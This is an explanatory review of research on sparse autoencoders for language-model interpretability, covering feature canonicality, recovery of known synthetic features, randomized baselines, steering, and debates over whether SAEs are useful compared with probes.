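An SAE's size is an arbitrary choice, like its random seed. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) examines whether SAEs of different sizes find the same features. The paper calls a set of features *canonical* if it is unique, complete and made of parts that can't be divided further.

Leask and colleagues tested for completeness by adding latents from a larger SAE to a smaller one. If a latent duplicates something the smaller SAE already represents, the reconstruction gets worse because the same information is added twice. If the latent is new, the reconstruction improves. When they compared GPT-2 SAEs with 768 and 1,536 latents, 657 latents in the larger SAE had no close counterpart in the smaller one, including one for the phrase "make sure". The smaller SAE was therefore missing some information entirely,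 in addition to describing some things too coarsely.

Larger SAEs can combine features that a smaller one keeps apart. Suppose a model represents three colours and three shapes. With six latents, a blue square activates two of them, "blue" and "square". With nine latents, an SAE can have one for each combination, so a blue square activates only one. The nine-latent code is sparser, so the training objective favours it, although it no longer separates colour from shape.

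Leask and colleagues looked for such combinations by training a second SAE, which they call a *meta-SAE*, on the dictionary vectors of the first. It had 2,304 latents and used about four of them to describe each of 49,152 dictionary vectors. A latent for Albert Einstein, for example, split into parts for scientists, famous people, Germany, space and words beginning with E. As a check, they gave a language model the descriptions of a latent's parts and asked it to pick the latent from five candidates. It chose correctly 73 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for guessing.

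The Einstein example shows that the latent has parts, but the latent may be more than their sum. The meta-SAE explained only 55 per cent of the variance of the dictionary vectors. Some of the rest could be information specific to Einstein, which a model would need in order to recall facts about him. The evidence against a single correct dictionary size is stronger, because the smaller SAEs miss features and the larger ones combine them. Leask and colleagues recommend trying several sizes and choosing the one that suits the task. They studied only two language models and no very large SAEs.

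VAE researchers had a similar dispute over which list of factors to use, but those working with rendered images at least had one list from the program that generated the images.

### Recovery of known features

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, tested SAEs on synthetic activations whose true features were known. They drew 3,200 random feature directions in 100 dimensions and built each activation as a sum of about 20 of them, with varying strengths. The SAEs had 3,200 latents and the right number of active ones, so their size and sparsity matched the data. A true feature counted as recovered if some dictionary vector came close to its direction.

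The test had two versions. In the simpler one, all features were equally common. In the other, which was closer to language, the most common features were active on about 6 per cent of inputs and the rarest on about three in a million.

| SAE | Equally common: recovered | Unequal: recovered |
|---|---|---|
| TopK | 99.9% | 43% |
| BatchTopK, JumpReLU, Matryoshka | almost none | 7–9% |

For example, BatchTopK recovered 3 of the 3,200 features in the simpler version. Yet the three failing designs still explained about 67 per cent of the variance in that version, and all four designs explained about 71 per cent in the harder one. A sparse autoencoder can therefore reconstruct its input well even when its dictionary is almost entirely wrong.

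The comparison with the 2019 theorem fails here because TopK recovered nearly all the features from the same kind of data, so the information was present and the other designs failed to use it. In the harder version, all the designs found mainly the most frequent features. Song and colleagues saw the same bias in their own artificial data, where an SAE with too few latents assigned about 2.6 times as many latents to a group of features that was twice as common.

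The features in Korznikov and colleagues' experiment occur independently, so they argue that more realistic data would only make the task harder. They are right about correlations, which can make a dictionary of merged features sparser than the true one. *SynthSAEBench*, a 2026 benchmark by Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, provides artificial data for testing such cases. But using only 100 dimensions makes the experiment harder than it needs to be. Two random directions then have a cosine similarity of about 0.1, so 20 active features of strength 1 change the measured strength of an inactive feature by about √20 × 0.1, or 0.45. Around 40 of the 3,180 inactive features would therefore look at least as strong as a typical active one. With 160 active features in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions, the change would be only 0.26. We therefore can't infer much about language models from the exact recovery rates,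 though the gap between reconstruction and recovery is still a reason for caution.

### Partly random SAEs

When the true features are unknown, researchers judge SAEs by proxies. To test these proxies, Korznikov and colleagues compared ordinary SAEs with ones they had prevented from learning properly. In one baseline, the dictionary vectors are random and fixed, and training changes only the encoder. In another, the encoder's vectors are random and fixed, and training changes only its thresholds and the dictionary. In a third, the *soft-frozen* baseline, training can change each dictionary vector, but the vector must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point.

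Two of the tests need some explanation. In *sparse probing*, the program picks the one latent that best indicates a concept, such as a text's topic, and trains a classifier on it. Guessing gives 0.50. *Causal editing* tests whether one can change a single fact. The program replaces some of the latents for "Paris" with those for "Tokyo", and the model should now place Paris in Japan but still say that its people speak French. The score is the average of two parts, whether the target fact changed and whether the other facts stayed the same. These are the results for BatchTopK on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B:

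| SAE | Explained variance | Sparse probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen dictionary | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Random dictionary | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Random encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

In a fourth test, a language model describes a latent from the examples that activate it most, then uses the description to predict where else the latent will be active. The soft-frozen SAE scored 0.88 and the trained one 0.90.

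Korznikov and colleagues conclude that the baselines match trained SAEs, and that good scores therefore don't prove an SAE has found meaningful features. The table supports this best for sparse probing. With 73,728 latents to choose from, some latent will indicate almost any concept by chance. The untrained image network, with about 1,000 latents, got a respectable FactorVAE score for the same reason.

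The result for causal editing is weaker than it looks, because an edit that changes nothing scores about 0.5 by failing completely on the first part and succeeding completely on the second. The random dictionary's 0.55 is barely above that, while the trained SAE scored 0.72. On layer 19, even the trained SAE scored only 0.51, so the comparison there is uninformative.

Only the soft-frozen SAE comes close to the trained one on editing and reconstruction, and it is much less random than its name suggests. A vector with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can have a similarity of 0.6 to any direction perpendicular to that starting point, whereas two random directions in 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that there is practically no chance of a feature lying within reach of a soft-frozen vector. Their calculation rules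 out a close match but not a similarity of 0.6, which may be enough to pass these tests when the encoder is trained.

Across two models, several layers and two designs, with three seeds each, trained SAEs had significantly higher explained variance than the baselines in all 30 comparisons. They also scored significantly higher in 21 of 30 comparisons for sparse probing and 20 of 30 for causal editing. The baselines are most useful as a minimum standard. If a new design can't clearly beat them on a test, its score on that test is no evidence that it has found real features. Korznikov and colleagues describe their results as a criticism of evaluation methods, not a verdict on SAEs.

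They also report that TopK outperformed its partly random versions by no more than the other designs outperformed theirs, and infer that TopK's success on artificial data doesn't carry over to language models. But if these tests can't detect whether an SAE has found the true features, they can't show that TopK failed to find them.

Agreement between seeds seems to be a more demanding test than scoring automatic descriptions of the latents. Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, which has learned nothing about language. Descriptions of the latents could still score highly, but hardly any latents were stable across runs. However, like the VAE selection method of Duan and colleagues, agreement doesn't show whether the features found in every run are the right ones.

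Gerasimov and colleagues also used agreement between runs to initialize a new SAE. They pooled latents from several runs, removed near-duplicates, and kept the ones that reappeared most often. After brief further training, the new SAE reconstructed the activations about as well as an ordinary SAE and had fewer unstable latents.

### Steering one concept at a time

Researchers also want to *steer* a model by adding a latent's dictionary vector to the activations, for example to make the output more formal. This requires a latent that changes only one concept. *From Isolation to Entanglement* (Mueller et al., 2025) tested SAEs on known concepts with scores like those developed for VAEs. Disentanglement was high, but completeness was low because each concept was spread over many latents. Supervised probes did better. Steering with a single latent changed several concepts.

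An SAE latent can score high on disentanglement and still steer poorly, because the encoder vector that determines its activation is separate from the dictionary vector that steering adds. For example, if French and formality have perpendicular directions in the activations, a latent might have the encoder vector (0, 1), so that it responds only to formality, and the dictionary vector (0.6, 0.8). A score computed from the code would rate this latent as perfectly disentangled, but steering with a strength of 5 would raise formality by 4 and French by 3.

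In practice, absorption can cause steering to change concepts other than the intended one. Steering with the latent for "short" in Gemma 2 2B, for example, should also make other S words more likely. Even a perfect dictionary vector controls only one layer, and later layers may respond to a change in one concept by changing others.

VAEs have a similar gap, since researchers compute scores from the encoder and use traversals to see what the decoder does. But a VAE's encoder and decoder are trained together, and the decoder produces the final image. An SAE's reconstruction instead passes through the rest of a language model, which was not trained with the SAE.

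### The dispute over usefulness

Some of the strongest criticism of SAEs comes from comparisons with simpler methods. Korznikov and colleagues cite several from 2025. *AxBench*, by Wu, Arora and colleagues, tested methods for steering language models and detecting concepts in them, and reported in its subtitle that even simple baselines outperform SAEs. One such baseline for steering is asking for the desired behaviour in the prompt. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, by Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, compared classifiers trained on SAE latents with ordinary probes trained on the activations, and found no consistent advantage for the latents. Google DeepMind's interpretability team also reported negative results on practical tasks and gave SAE research a lower priority.

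It's not surprising that probes do well in these comparisons, since they learn from labels for the concept and can use whichever direction best predicts those labels. An SAE learns its directions without labels and may not find one that fits the concept. Unsupervised VAEs have the same disadvantage compared with networks trained on labels.

A probe is no help, however, to someone who doesn't yet know which concept to look for. Peng, Movva and colleagues draw this distinction in their 2025 paper *Use sparse autoencoders to discover unknown concepts, not to act on known concepts*, which *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) cites. For example, a researcher might use an SAE to list the themes in a large collection of texts, then test with other methods whether one of the themes predicts an outcome of interest.

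A dictionary can be less exact and still be useful for discovering concepts. If an SAE splits a concept over three latents, or merges two concepts in one, the researcher can still notice the concept and collect labels for it. A false lead wastes time but should fail the later test. The partly random SAEs show that this test is needed, because convincing descriptions are easy to obtain.

Missing features are a bigger problem for this use. Over a third of the latents in Paulo and Belrose's Pythia SAEs appeared in only one of nine runs, and on Korznikov and colleagues' artificial data, the features that SAEs missed were the rare ones. Someone who searches a single SAE for signs of deception and finds none has therefore learned little about whether the model represents deception. Training several SAEs and pooling their latents would make the search more thorough, but it can't show that no features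 are missing.
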